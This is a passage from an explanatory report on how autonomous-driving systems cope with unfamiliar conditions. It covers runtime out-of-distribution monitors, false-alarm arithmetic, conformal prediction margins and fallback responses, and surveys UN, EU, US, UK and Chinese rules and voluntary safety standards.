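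None of these experiments tested a driving model in another city, where many of the differences are unrelated to image quality. A detector could handle every kind of artificial fog and still draw boxes that are too short for American cars. Dong and colleagues' set includes stretched and shrunken objects, which come closer to testing for that error, but image corruptions can't test whether a planner can drive on the left. A developer still needs a separate cross-dataset test for each new place.

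## Recognising unfamiliar conditions while driving

No developer can test a vehicle in every place and every kind of weather before launch. A vehicle that can't drive well everywhere could at least detect when conditions become unfamiliar, then slow down, hand control to a person or stop. This requires a runtime monitor, a component that checks during the drive whether the system's inputs or outputs can be trusted. Regulators expect an ADS to recognise the limits of its ODD, but a monitor also has to detect unfamiliar conditions inside the ODD, like the rare European sign in Hodge and colleagues' example.

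### The steps of a runtime monitor

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, describe a monitor for camera images. With a response added, it works as follows:

1. A neural network turns each camera frame into a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises what the image contains.
2. The monitor compares this vector with the vectors of the training images and calculates a score for how unfamiliar the frame is.
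3. It compares the score with a threshold, which the developer has set using a few familiar and unfamiliar images.
4. If the score is above the threshold, the vehicle responds, for example by slowing down.

The network in the first step can be the driving model itself or a separate one. Keser and colleagues use pretrained networks such as CLIP and DINO, because a driving model's own features may not be rich enough to reveal what is new. A separate network also lets the developer monitor a driving model without access to its internal layers. But a separate network may react to differences that don't affect the driving.

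### Four kinds of score

Distance-based methods measure how far a frame's feature vector lies from those of the training images. The most common measure is the Mahalanobis distance. If f(x) is the feature vector of frame x, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the training vectors, then

M(x) = √((f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ))

The covariance matrix accounts for how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 in the training images. A frame in which both are 2 above average has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1. If one is 2 above average and the other 2 below, the distance is 8.9, because this combination hardly ever occurs in training. The straight-line distance is 2.8 in both cases.

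A single mean is a poor summary if the training vectors form separate clusters, such as day and night scenes. Density-based methods instead estimate how common each region of feature space is. A Gaussian mixture model represents the training vectors as K overlapping clusters,

p(f) = Σ_k π_k N(f; μ_k, Σ_k)

where π_k is the share of cluster k and N is the normal density. The unfamiliarity score is −log p(f). A normalizing flow does the same job with a neural network that learns a reversible mapping from the feature vectors to a standard normal distribution.

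Reconstruction methods use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The network learns to rebuild training images accurately, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image suggests that the original is unlike the training images. But a familiar, crowded street may be harder to rebuild than an unfamiliar, empty one.

Ensemble methods use disagreement between several models trained on the same data as a sign of unfamiliar conditions. Filos and colleagues' planner used this disagreement when choosing a path. Running several models takes more computing time than running one, and the models may all make the same mistake.

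Distance-based methods did best overall in 2026 tests of nine detectors on simulated and real driving images. Density-based methods were close behind, and reconstruction methods were less consistent. The tests covered three kinds of artificially altered weather and four kinds of adversarial attack, in which someone deliberately changes an image to mislead the network. However, artificial fog is a weak guide to how perception models perform in real fog.

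### Setting the threshold

A stricter threshold rejects more errors but also more correct outputs. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2023) measured this trade-off for three semantic segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes. The researchers calculated a Mahalanobis distance for each pixel, using a separate mean and covariance for each class, and rejected pixels whose distance exceeded a threshold. They defined risk as 1 minus the intersection over union of the remaining pixels, and coverage as the share of pixels that remained.

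The table gives the coverage, in percent, that each network could keep without exceeding a risk of 15 percent. KITTI-360 was recorded in Karlsruhe, and A2D2 is Audi's dataset from southern Germany.

| Test data | PSPNet | DeepLab (MobileNet) | DeepLab (ResNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation | 99.2 | 98.2 | 98.7 |
| KITTI-360 validation | 86.2 | 46.4 | 93.5 |
| A2D2 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 42.7 |
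| BDD100K, United States | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| BDD100K, Israel | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

On BDD100K, the networks could meet the limit only by rejecting more than 99 percent of the image, leaving a planner almost nothing to work from. Even the best network had a risk of 28.6 percent when it kept half the pixels. On several datasets, PSPNet's risk rose as the threshold became stricter, because the monitor discarded correctly classified pixels. Differences in camera angle and labelling may explain some of the poor results. But the researchers set a separate threshold for each image, which they say isn't feasible on the road, so a real monitor would probably do worse.

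To set the limit on shift that they call for, Sikar and Garcez tried several measures of the difference between images. One compares the histograms of pixel values in a training image and a new image:

overlap = (1/t) × Σ_x min(P(x), Q(x))

Here P(x) and Q(x) count how often pixel value x occurs in each image, and t is the total count. In the simulated driving experiments, steering became unsafe at a shift of between 40 and 80 added to every pixel value. For two pairs of frames, the overlap was 0.63 and 0.37 at a shift of 40, and 0.28 and 0.16 at a shift of 80. An overlap threshold of about 0.3 would separate the two shifts in these examples, but only narrowly. A histogram also doesn't record where pixels are, so an image turned upside down would have an overlap of 1 with the original.

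Many conditions have no natural boundary between familiar and unfamiliar. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) reports tests on Cityscapes images at three fog intensities. Light fog was hard to detect because the images still resembled the training data. A developer therefore has to measure how fog changes the driving to decide how much is too much, because the unfamiliarity score alone doesn't show this.

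### Unfamiliar movements

A camera monitor may find nothing unusual about a clear, sunny street where another driver is behaving erratically. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) proposes a score for prediction models that covers such cases. In principle, a large prediction error would reveal unfamiliar behaviour, but the vehicle can't measure that error until the predicted time has passed. The paper avoids this problem by making the model predict past events instead.

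They take the recorded past of a road user, usually a few seconds, and split it into two halves. The prediction model's existing encoder, which they leave unchanged, processes the first half and the surrounding scene. A new decoder then predicts the second half from the encoder's output z. It gives a probability distribution over possible paths, and its loss is

L_past = −log p(second half | z)

If h is the input to the decoder's last layer, the unfamiliarity score is the length of the gradient of this loss:

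S = ‖∇_h L_past‖₂

The gradient measures how sharply the loss changes when the network's internal representation changes slightly. De Vita and colleagues expect it to be larger for unfamiliar behaviour, because the representation would need a bigger correction to fit what happened.

The test of the gradient score used a dataset with recordings from six locations, two of which did not appear in training. The test data also contained rain, sleet and snow. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random scores would give 50 percent. The gradient score reached 71.0 percent, compared with 56.8 percent for the best earlier method and 51 to 53 percent for methods based on ensembles. Using the loss instead of its gradient gave only about 51 percent. The gradient score is a clear improvement on the earlier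 methods, but it still ranks about three in ten pairs the wrong way round.

On Argoverse, the researchers removed left turns, right turns or fast driving from the training data and treated them as unfamiliar. AUROC was between 70 and 79 percent, but results varied more between runs. The unfamiliar movements also often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones. The researchers suspect that training on the reduced data had not converged. Whatever the cause, a monitor that flags large gradients could fail on such data.

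De Vita and colleagues also tested whether the score could warn of collisions in a simple traffic simulator. They compared the score one second before impact in 1,000 collisions with the score in 1,000 safe drives. At intersections, AUROC was 96.1 percent for the gradient score and 64.3 percent for an autoencoder. When vehicles merged, both reached 99.9 percent. The score took 3 to 4 milliseconds to calculate, fast enough for use in a moving vehicle.

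### Why most alarms can be false

Half the drives in that test ended in a collision. In real traffic, dangerous or unfamiliar moments are rare, and this greatly reduces the share of alarms that are correct. If π is the share of frames that are unfamiliar, d the share of these that the monitor detects, and a its false-alarm rate on familiar frames, then

share of alarms that are correct = πd / (πd + (1 − π)a)

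Suppose a monitor flags 95 percent of unfamiliar frames and 5 percent of familiar ones, and one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar. In a million frames, 100 are unfamiliar and the monitor detects 95 of them. It also raises 49,995 false alarms, so only about 0.2 percent of its alarms are correct. At ten frames a second, it raises a false alarm every two seconds on average.

AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how rare unfamiliar frames are. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) recommends the area under the precision-recall curve for data in which unfamiliar cases are rare. Another common measure, FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar frames a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 percent of familiar frames. At that threshold, the detector always raises false alarms on the other 5 percent of familiar frames. In the example,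 99.8 percent of alarms would be false even for a detector with a perfect FPR95 of zero.

For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 frames without any loss of detection. One way to reduce false alarms is to combine several frames. Suppose the vehicle responds only if at least five of the ten frames in a second raise an alarm, and one second in 10,000 is unfamiliar throughout. If the monitor's errors in neighbouring frames were independent, the probability of a false response in a familiar second would be

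Σ_{k=5}^{10} C(10, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(10−k) = 0.000064

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of ten. The vehicle would respond to nearly every unfamiliar second, about 61 percent of its responses would be correct, and a false response would occur about once in four and a half hours.

Neighbouring frames are far from independent. A low sun may look unfamiliar in every frame until the car turns. If harmless conditions like this affect 0.5 percent of the seconds spent driving in familiar conditions, only about 2 percent of the monitor's responses are correct. Collecting more frames won't help much, because the monitor makes the same mistake in each one.

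Waiting also takes time that the vehicle may not have. Five frames take half a second, in which a car travels 7 metres at 50 km/h and 15 metres at 110 km/h. Suppose a car driving at 50 km/h is one second away from a stationary obstacle. If it brakes immediately at 7 metres per second squared, it stops just short of the obstacle. If it waits half a second for more frames before braking, it hits the obstacle at about 35 km/h.

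### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar frames would not be a perfect detector of errors. Suppose 1 percent of frames are unfamiliar, and a perception model makes a mistake in 10 percent of these and in 0.5 percent of the rest. The detector would raise an alarm for every unfamiliar frame, although the model handles 90 percent of them correctly. It would also miss the 83 percent of the model's mistakes that happen in familiar frames.

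Detecting out-of-distribution samples and detecting a classifier's mistakes on familiar data may require different scores. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports that the Mahalanobis distance was among the best methods for the first task but did significantly worse at the second. Another score, KLoSNet, did best in every test that combined the two tasks.

Unfamiliarity is still a useful warning sign. When Keser and colleagues used their monitor to filter out images it rated as unfamiliar, segmentation accuracy on the remaining images improved, and stricter filtering improved it further. But an input monitor can't detect when a planner responds poorly to something the vehicle has recognised, as happened when a Waymo car drove into floodwater. Detecting this requires a check on the planned trajectory.

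### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses the model's errors, rather than the familiarity of its inputs, to set a margin around each prediction. The margin is wide enough to contain the true outcome with a chosen probability.

Suppose a model predicts where pedestrians will be in two seconds. The developer runs it on K recorded cases that it did not train on and measures the distance between the predicted and actual positions. The developer then sorts these errors from smallest to largest and sets the margin C to the error at position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, so that it covers at least a share 1 − δ of new cases. With 99 cases and δ = 0.1, C is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 1.2 metres, the planner keeps the vehicle at least 1.2 metres from each predicted position.

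If the new case comes from the same distribution as the 99 recorded ones, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when all 100 errors are sorted by size. The new error is therefore no larger than the 90th smallest recorded error at least 90 percent of the time. This guarantee holds for any prediction model, though a poor model will have a large margin. The 90 percent is an average over all conditions, so coverage could be 95 percent by day and much lower at night.

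Under distribution shift, a new error is no longer equally likely to fall at each rank among the earlier errors. Suppose the errors follow an exponential distribution and are 50 percent larger on average in a new city. A margin that contained 90 percent of pedestrians in the old city contains only 78 percent in the new one, so the share outside it more than doubles.

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, use a robust version that widens the margin:

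C_rob = C + Δ(r)

Here r is an upper limit on the distance between the old and new error distributions, and Δ(r) is the correction this limit requires. With the distance measure in their experiments, the limit means that one could turn the old distribution into the new one without moving any error by more than r. The correction is then r itself, so with r = 0.4 metres, the margin in the example grows from 1.2 to 1.6 metres.

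The guarantee now depends on knowing r, which Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge is impossible without some prior knowledge. They estimate r from a small amount of data from the new conditions or, if they have none, from the most similar conditions they have already seen. To keep the margin small, they also assume that the vehicle can observe a quantity that describes how conditions have changed, such as traffic density or visibility. A generative model produces artificial prediction errors for the observed value, and the planner uses these to set the margin. The guarantee also requires the planner to find a path outside all the margins at every step, which is impossible if the margins become too wide.

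The researchers tested the method in a simulated two-lane corridor with one controlled vehicle and two moving obstacles. They varied the obstacles' speeds and destinations slightly to create ten sets of conditions, and trained the generative model on five. With the robust margins, the vehicle was almost always safe, and the predictions achieved the intended 90 percent coverage in all ten. With fixed margins from the original conditions, the vehicle collided frequently when it planned only once, at the start. Replanning during the drive prevented many of these collisions, even when coverage fell.

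Most of the unseen conditions lay between ones in the training data, so the experiment provides little evidence about an entirely new kind of shift, such as pedestrians who follow different crossing conventions. Computing time could also be a problem. Each planning step took less than half a second with 500 to 1,000 artificial samples, which Rahaman and colleagues consider fast enough for real-time use. But the simulated vehicle updated its position every eighth of a second, so a calculation that takes close to half a second would be out of date before it finished.

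### Slowing, handing over and stopping

Once the monitor raises an alarm, the vehicle has to do something safer than carry on. Henriksson and colleagues note that rejecting an uncertain prediction doesn't remove the risk, and suggest the vehicle proceed with caution. Slowing down is often a good first response because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs 13.8 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 5 metres from 30 km/h.

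A driver who has been reading when a level 3 system asks them to take over may need several seconds to understand the traffic. Until then, the system must keep driving safely in the conditions that triggered the alarm. Before it can stop safely, a level 4 vehicle may need to change lanes or find a hard shoulder, using the perception and planning software that the monitor has just flagged as unreliable.

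Stopping in a traffic lane can be more dangerous than driving on. Suppose continuing through truly unfamiliar conditions has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a crash, and an emergency stop on a freeway has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one. With the single-frame monitor above, 0.19 percent of alarms are correct, so the additional risk of ignoring an alarm is 0.0019 × 0.01, or about 1 in 53,000. Stopping at every alarm would be about five times as dangerous as ignoring them all. If 61 percent of alarms were correct, ignoring one would carry a risk of about 1 in 160, and stopping would be much safer.

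The threshold should therefore depend on the response. A vehicle can slow down slightly on weak evidence, because slowing for a false alarm does little harm on most roads, but it needs stronger evidence before it stops in a live lane. The same alarm might justify stopping on a quiet side street but not on a freeway.

Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers plan these immediate responses before deployment, along with a procedure for assessing each alert and correcting its cause. Repeated alerts at the same junction might mean that the model needs more training data from there. The operator can route its vehicles around that junction until the developer has fixed the problem.

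## What current standards and regulations require

Most current rules require a manufacturer to state where and when its vehicle will drive, and to argue with evidence that it will be safe there. That argument should cover conditions unlike the training data, but the manufacturer has a lot of freedom in how to do this. The United Nations, the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom do not require the kind of test that Canevaro and colleagues ran on five planners, in which software drives in unfamiliar cities, and do not limit how much performance may drop there.

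### The two UN regulations

On June 24, 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted one set of requirements for automated driving systems as both UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 treaty, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26), under a 1998 treaty. Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, explains the difference. In places that apply a UN Regulation, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale, and members recognise one another's approvals. A GTR is only a template, and the United States, China and Canada, which belong only to the 1998 treaty, each decide how much of it to put into national law.

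Reports at the time gave different dates for the rules to take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that they were expected to take effect in about a month, and ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave the date as late July 2026. An AFP report in The Korea Herald quoted a UN official who expected January 2027.

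In a formal notice on July 30, 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the members of the 1958 treaty six months to object to Regulation No. 185. The regulation will enter into force on January 30, 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the 62 members, meaning at least 13, object.

GTR 26 entered the 1998 treaty's registry on June 24, 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Twelve members voted for it, including the United States, China and the EU, and three abstained. Its registration does not bind any manufacturer.

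### The safety case

Both UN documents centre on the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the January draft by the law firm Sidley, says the manufacturer must show that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk.

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its robotaxi detects pedestrians reliably throughout its ODD. It might divide this into separate claims for dry days, dry nights and rainy nights, and support each with road tests, simulation or scores on recorded data. An assessor can then look for the weakest claim and ask for more data if, for example, the rainy-night test included only 100 pedestrians. But if the manufacturer makes one claim about all conditions and supports it with a low overall miss rate, the assessor may not notice how little of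 the data comes from rainy nights.

The manufacturer must also run a safety management system, a set of company processes that cover the vehicle from development to retirement, with regular internal and external audits. Such a system could require engineers to rerun old scenarios, including those with school buses, before each software release. An audit would check whether they did, but it wouldn't necessarily show whether the scenarios were varied enough.

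The requirements for driving are qualitative. Sidley quotes one that says "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft, so it sets no numerical limit on loss under distribution shift. According to Inside Global Tech, the rules also prescribe no fixed test procedures, so a manufacturer doesn't have to run a cross-dataset test.

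The rules deliberately rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria, a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). The last amendments before the vote were largely editorial, though they also changed provisions on fallback and data recording.

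### Covering the operational design domain

A manufacturer must describe its system's operational design domain (ODD), including geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users, according to Sidley. Inside Global Tech reports that regulators then audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions.

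Covering an ODD can mean testing each condition at least once or testing every combination of conditions. If an ODD includes day and night, dry weather and rain, and urban and rural roads, one test on a dry urban road by day and another on a rainy rural road at night would include all six conditions but only two of the eight combinations. Mallak and Maalouf found that the effects of combined changes can't be calculated from the effects of single ones, so an assessor should ask which combinations the manufacturer tested.

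Scenario lists also depend on what their compilers thought to include. An annex to the UN rules describes animal behaviour in as much detail as pedestrian and cyclist behaviour, which should prompt manufacturers to test for a deer on the road. In May 2026 Sentient Futures proposed also including animals in the definition of other road users. Some experts asked whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question.

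An even more basic limitation is that scenario coverage doesn't describe the training data, which distribution shift depends on. A planner can pass a test on one roundabout because that roundabout resembles one in its training data. The assessor would need to know what was in the training data to judge how well the result generalizes to other roundabouts.

### Simulation and monitoring after launch

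Manufacturers may combine simulation, track tests and road tests, but they must show that their simulator is credible and explain its limits. The authority may ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests. Validating a simulator in one condition, such as on dry roads, doesn't show that it is realistic in another, such as rain. In the SHIFT simulator, rain made a segmentation model's confidence far less reliable, while real rain in BDD100K hardly affected that reliability.

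After launch, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use what it learns to update its hazard analysis. This is the only part of the UN rules that guarantees evidence from actual conditions of use, including unforeseen ones, but that evidence is collected when the vehicles are already carrying passengers.

Because crashes are rare, regulators want earlier warning signs. The European Commission presented some simple, possible indicators to the UN drafting group in October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The Commission tested them on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and time to collision did so with an AUROC of 0.832. The recordings are of human drivers, so the indicators must also work on data from robotaxis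 before anyone can rely on them for those vehicles.

GlobalAutoRegs reports that the Commission has also proposed amendments, including a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet and measurable criteria for classifying events. The recovery plan would address cases such as a thousand robotaxis making the same mistake in the same storm. The UN working party on automated vehicles has set up a task force on exchanging information about scenarios. If manufacturers shared what they learn, one company could test its vehicles on an unexpected flood that another company's vehicles had encountered.

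### The competent and careful driver

The UN rules require an automated driving system (ADS) to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). They do not specify how to measure such a driver's performance. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the United Kingdom proposed guidance in May 2026 under which each manufacturer would explain how it applies the requirement and allows for national differences. The manufacturer could use a model of a reference driver or compare the system's behaviour with that of careful human drivers.

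An older rule, UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, has a well-known example of a reference driver. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then reaches a deceleration of 0.774 g over 0.6 seconds. From 60 km/h, the driver would stop in about 42 metres:

- 19.2 metres before braking starts
- 9.5 metres while the braking force builds up
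- 13.6 metres at full braking

The reference driver would avoid a stationary car that comes into view 50 metres ahead, but would hit one that comes into view at 30 metres. A system that hits the car has therefore done worse than the reference driver only in the first case.

This gives a clear standard for reaction and braking but none for recognising something strange. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk, whether it is an ordinary car or a fallen billboard. Real drivers may take longer, but most will realise that they can't drive through a billboard, whereas a learned detector may never classify it as an obstacle. A manufacturer could therefore use a reference driver without testing the situations where people have the largest advantage over learned systems.

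### Guidance and drafts on artificial intelligence

A UN guidance document is meant to explain what evidence satisfies the rules. The May 2026 version sets the regulatory text beside explanations and examples, and covers topics such as the credibility of simulations and the tests authorities run to confirm a manufacturer's claims, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). The working party revised the draft in September and sent it as an informal document to the forum's November 16–20 session. The forum could adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Manufacturers that apply for approval in February will therefore have only a draft to work from.

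Distribution shift appears by name in a different draft, the first consolidated draft from the forum's group on artificial intelligence, dated May 12, 2026. The forum decided to set up the group in March 2025 after the United Kingdom and Germany proposed it, arguing that approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI, GlobalAutoRegs reports. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the draft lists risks at each stage of an AI system's life: distribution shift in data management, lack of robustness in models and training, insufficient test coverage in verification, and concept drift, or gradual concept shift, in operation.

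For each risk, the draft gives examples of good practice from standards, research and regulation. An authority could use it as a checklist of questions for a manufacturer, but it is a reference document and does not require the manufacturer to reach any particular result. According to GlobalAutoRegs, comments on the group's work include a proposal to cite ISO 34502, discussed below, as a way to assess scenario coverage.

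In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that manufacturers run an AI management system, with processes for data, model development, testing and changes. GlobalAutoRegs notes that this would avoid the need for AI test procedures for individual products and for new approval when a manufacturer updates a model. Manufacturers could then correct faults quickly. But D'Amour and colleagues found that retrained models with the same ordinary test score can behave quite differently under stress tests, so an audit of the process would miss some changes that matter. A 2023 draft UN resolution was stricter about updates, recommending that they not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

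The UN rules may also change. Japan has asked the drafting group to consider whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, because it is hard to tell why a single network made a particular decision. The group plans at least two rounds of amendments under its mandate, with final drafts by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### The European Union

The EU has had binding rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* originally covered three uses: driving within a predefined area, driving on a predefined route between two hubs, and automated parking. Confining vehicles to these uses limits the range of shifts they can encounter, much as geofencing does. The regulation's current consolidated version dates from March 24, 2026.

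Within those limits, the regulation lists several conditions in which learned systems fail. Its definition of operational safety covers hazards that arise without a fault, including missed detections and disturbances such as fog, rain, shadows and sunlight. The manufacturer must choose ordinary, critical and failure scenarios for its tests. Critical scenarios include very improbable events, heavy rain, and low sun that blinds the cameras.

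The standard of safety is less demanding than this list suggests. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. Suppose that a human driver's risk is the same in all conditions, and that a robotaxi has half that risk in 99 percent of its driving but 20 times the risk on rainy nights, which make up the rest. Its overall risk relative to the human's is

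0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.695

so it is about 30 percent safer overall. If the share of rainy nights rises to 5 percent, the figure becomes 1.475, and the same robotaxi is nearly 50 percent more dangerous than a human driver.

The 2022 text also gives an example target of no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation. This limits total risk rather than loss under distribution shift. A manufacturer can't verify it directly before launch, because showing it with 95 percent confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death. Waymo's half a million trips a week, at ten minutes each, would take about seven years to reach that total. The manufacturer therefore has to rely on simulation and other indirect evidence, which again may not transfer to real roads.

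Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to a general duty of robustness. It requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life, and as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in the environment where they operate. Article 10 requires developers to choose data with account taken of the geographical and behavioural setting where the system is intended to work. A developer that trained its planner in Phoenix and sold it in Munich would have trouble meeting this duty without data from Germany or somewhere similar.

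But these articles don't apply directly to cars. Article 2 of the Act excludes products covered by certain existing laws, including those on vehicle approval, from most of its requirements. Article 109 instead requires the Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes detailed rules for automated vehicles. The Commission issued Regulation 2022/1426 under the law that Article 109 amends, but two years before the AI Act existed. Article 15 can therefore affect vehicles only through later amendments, and the Commission can choose what to include because it only has to take the requirements into account. Even if the Commission copied Article 15 in full, the copied text would set no measurable limit, because it requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness.

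### The United States, the United Kingdom and China

The United States has no federal safety standard for automated driving systems. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the standards for ordinary vehicles, and NHTSA can act when it finds a defect. Federal law therefore doesn't require a manufacturer to show how its system performs in unfamiliar conditions before it sells a vehicle. In Waymo's recalls, the evidence of a problem came from incidents on public roads. States may require more. California, for instance, approves the ODD of each driverless service.

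In January 2026 NHTSA invited comments on the draft global technical regulation (GTR), including whether it conflicts with US standards. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member of the treaty should start a national process to adopt all or part of a GTR, and explain in writing if it can't. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not adopt the text into its regulations. One obstacle is that federal safety standards must be specific and objective, whereas a safety case depends on an assessor's judgement.

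NHTSA is also revising its voluntary guidance and will accept comments until July 31, 2027. The planned chapters include safety cases, roadworks, driving competence and advanced test methods. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in February 2026, would expand the agency's authority over automated vehicles and replace the current mix of state rules.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 the government announced plans to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027. The test for unfamiliar conditions will depend on these principles and on the detailed rules for authorising vehicles. As a party to the 1958 treaty, the United Kingdom can also apply Regulation No. 185.

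China has gone further towards national requirements, publishing a mandatory standard for level 3 and level 4 systems, GB 44721:2026, on July 30, 2026. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 1, 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If a driver fails to take over from a level 3 system, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe stop and be able to change lanes to do so. China's delegate told the UN working party in January that the national rules build on the GTR draft but add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). China is therefore the most likely of these countries to have fixed tests, though a detailed test of emergency stops would not necessarily measure how well a system handles unfamiliar streets.

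### Voluntary standards

Manufacturers can use voluntary standards to build a safety case. The oldest of the main automotive safety standards, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken sensor or a software bug. It doesn't cover cases where a detector works as designed but misses a pedestrian in fog.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the system has malfunctioned. It calls the weakness in the system a functional insufficiency and the circumstance that exposes it a triggering condition. If a camera loses the car ahead in sun glare, the glare is the triggering condition. The developer identifies such conditions, estimates the risk, and then improves the system or restricts its use.

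The standard divides scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The developer can test whether its improvements work in known hazardous scenarios. Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder to address because nobody can write a test for them in advance. The developer has to search for them, for example by driving long distances or randomly varying simulated scenarios.

The search for unknown scenarios is the part of ISO 21448 closest to distribution shift, but its statistics assume that test hours come from the same distribution as hours in service, which is no longer true under shift. If that assumption holds and test drivers cover 30,000 hours without encountering a new hazard, they can conclude with 95 percent confidence that new hazards occur less than about once in 10,000 hours. Thirty thousand dry hours in Phoenix wouldn't have provided such a limit for floods in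 San Antonio.

**Assessing datasets.** ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this approach to AI in road vehicles. (A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.) Under it, developers must specify, design, check and maintain a dataset as they would a safety-related component. They should derive data requirements from the system's safety requirements and intended use, then verify that the data meet them. Relevant properties include completeness, accurate labels, representativeness and independence between the training and test sets.

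An assessor who checked the public datasets for these properties would find several known problems. For example, the training and test sets of nuScenes share streets, nuPlan lacks heavy rain and night driving, and KITTI contains unlabelled small cars.

Assessing a dataset can't replace testing the system. New drives through the same city can be independent of the training data and still come from the same distribution. To judge whether a dataset is representative, the developer has to describe where the system will be used, and may not know which features of that place matter. Few people would have listed the average length of parked cars as relevant before Wang and colleagues showed how much it affected detection.

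Assessment methods are still at an early stage in the UN process too. WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, submitted GlobalAutoRegs' *Guidance proposal for AI Dataset Assessment for Automated Driving Systems* (2025) to rule-makers in September 2025. The proposal has no binding force.

ISO 34502 sets out a scenario-based process for evaluating safety on limited-access highways. It groups the causes of critical scenarios into disturbances of perception (such as glare), traffic (such as a car cutting in), and vehicle control (such as a slippery road). This encourages developers to look beyond the weather and camera images. ISO 34503 provides a common structure for describing an operational design domain (ODD), with categories for the road and its surroundings, environmental conditions, and moving road users. Manufacturers that use it can describe "rain" in comparable terms, which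 would help an authority compare their tests. Neither standard measures how familiar a scenario is to a particular model.

UL 4600, first published in the United States in 2020, concerns the safety case. It is largely a list of topics, and the developer must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. For machine learning, these topics include the quality and coverage of the training data and the independence of the test data. The standard also calls for an independent assessment. It has no pass/fail criteria for driving performance, so a developer may meet it with a convincing argument based on tests it chooses.

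### Outcome-based rules and fixed tests

Two industry groups, OICA for carmakers and CLEPA for suppliers, welcomed the UN rules because they expect the safety-case approach to combine a high level of safety with room for innovation. Sidley puts the work on the GTR at about ten years, long enough for developers to replace chains of modules with end-to-end networks. A test written for the older systems, such as a minimum score for a separate pedestrian detector, would have been hard to apply to the newer ones.

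The risk of benchmark overfitting also supports industry's position, because a manufacturer could train a vehicle to brake for the exact dummy and street corner used in an official test.

Critics want pass-or-fail tests. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US organisation, has called for a "vision test" in which an automated vehicle must show that it detects and responds to people, vehicles and objects in its operating environment. The public would then not have to rely on the manufacturer's argument or on the skill of an assessor who may know far less about the system than the manufacturer. The test would also allow people to compare results from different companies.

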